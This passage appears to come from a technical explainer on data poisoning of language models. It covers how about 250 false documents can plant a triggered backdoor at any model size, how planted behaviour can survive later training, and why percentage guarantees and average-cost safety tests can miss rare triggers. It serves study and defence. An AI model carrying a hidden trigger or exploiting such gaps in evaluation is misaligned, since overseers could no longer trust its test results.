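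About 250 false documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of false examples was also the main factor in whether the attack succeeded during fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

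Anthropic limits the finding to simple triggers and low-stakes behaviours. Further training on clean text weakened the effect in some experiments, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that usually follows. Hu, Hu and colleagues later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that planted behaviour could survive such training and that tests on clean inputs showed no sign of it.

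More clean data can even strengthen a planted behaviour. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on 5,000 altered examples never showed the planted trait, answering in German. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. The paper suggests that contrast with the clean examples lets the model link the trait to the trigger. A minimum number of altered examples was still necessary.

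However, the number of corrupted examples an attacker needs can depend on the size of the data set. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, give limits on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to impose a whole policy, and these limits depend partly on how much data already exists. Average quality also depends on the corrupted share of the data, ε. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that predictions on clean text worsened roughly as a power of ε.

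### What this means for percentage guarantees

A guarantee that holds when a share ε of the training data is false also holds when the share is smaller. The largest model in the 2025 study trained on 260 billion tokens, of which about 420,000 came from 250 false documents. A guarantee that tolerated 0.001% false tokens would cover about six times that amount.

Even such a small percentage may be harmful and within an attacker's reach. As the data set grows, a fixed percentage allows more false documents, while the attacker may need no more than before. A developer who cannot rule out 250 false documents therefore needs a guarantee that covers at least that many. The voting certificates described earlier are already expressed as a number of records, but withstanding 250 added documents would require at least 500 separately trained models.

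A guarantee that limits average loss can hold even if a model behaves badly whenever a rare trigger appears in its input, because such rare cases hardly affect the average.

The 2025 study put false documents in the training data and did not evaluate a high-confidence safety test, so it does not show that a constant number of false records would break one. In a test based on a plain average of costs between 0 and 1, 250 false costs can shift the average by up to 0.0625 with 4,000 records, but by up to about 0.0006 with 400,000. A cost model may be more vulnerable because developers also produce it by fine-tuning, but the study did not test one.

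Even a test with accurate costs can miss a triggered behaviour. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 4,000 prompts has about a two-thirds chance of not containing it. Even if every triggered response had the maximum cost of 1, the expected average cost would rise by at most 0.0001.
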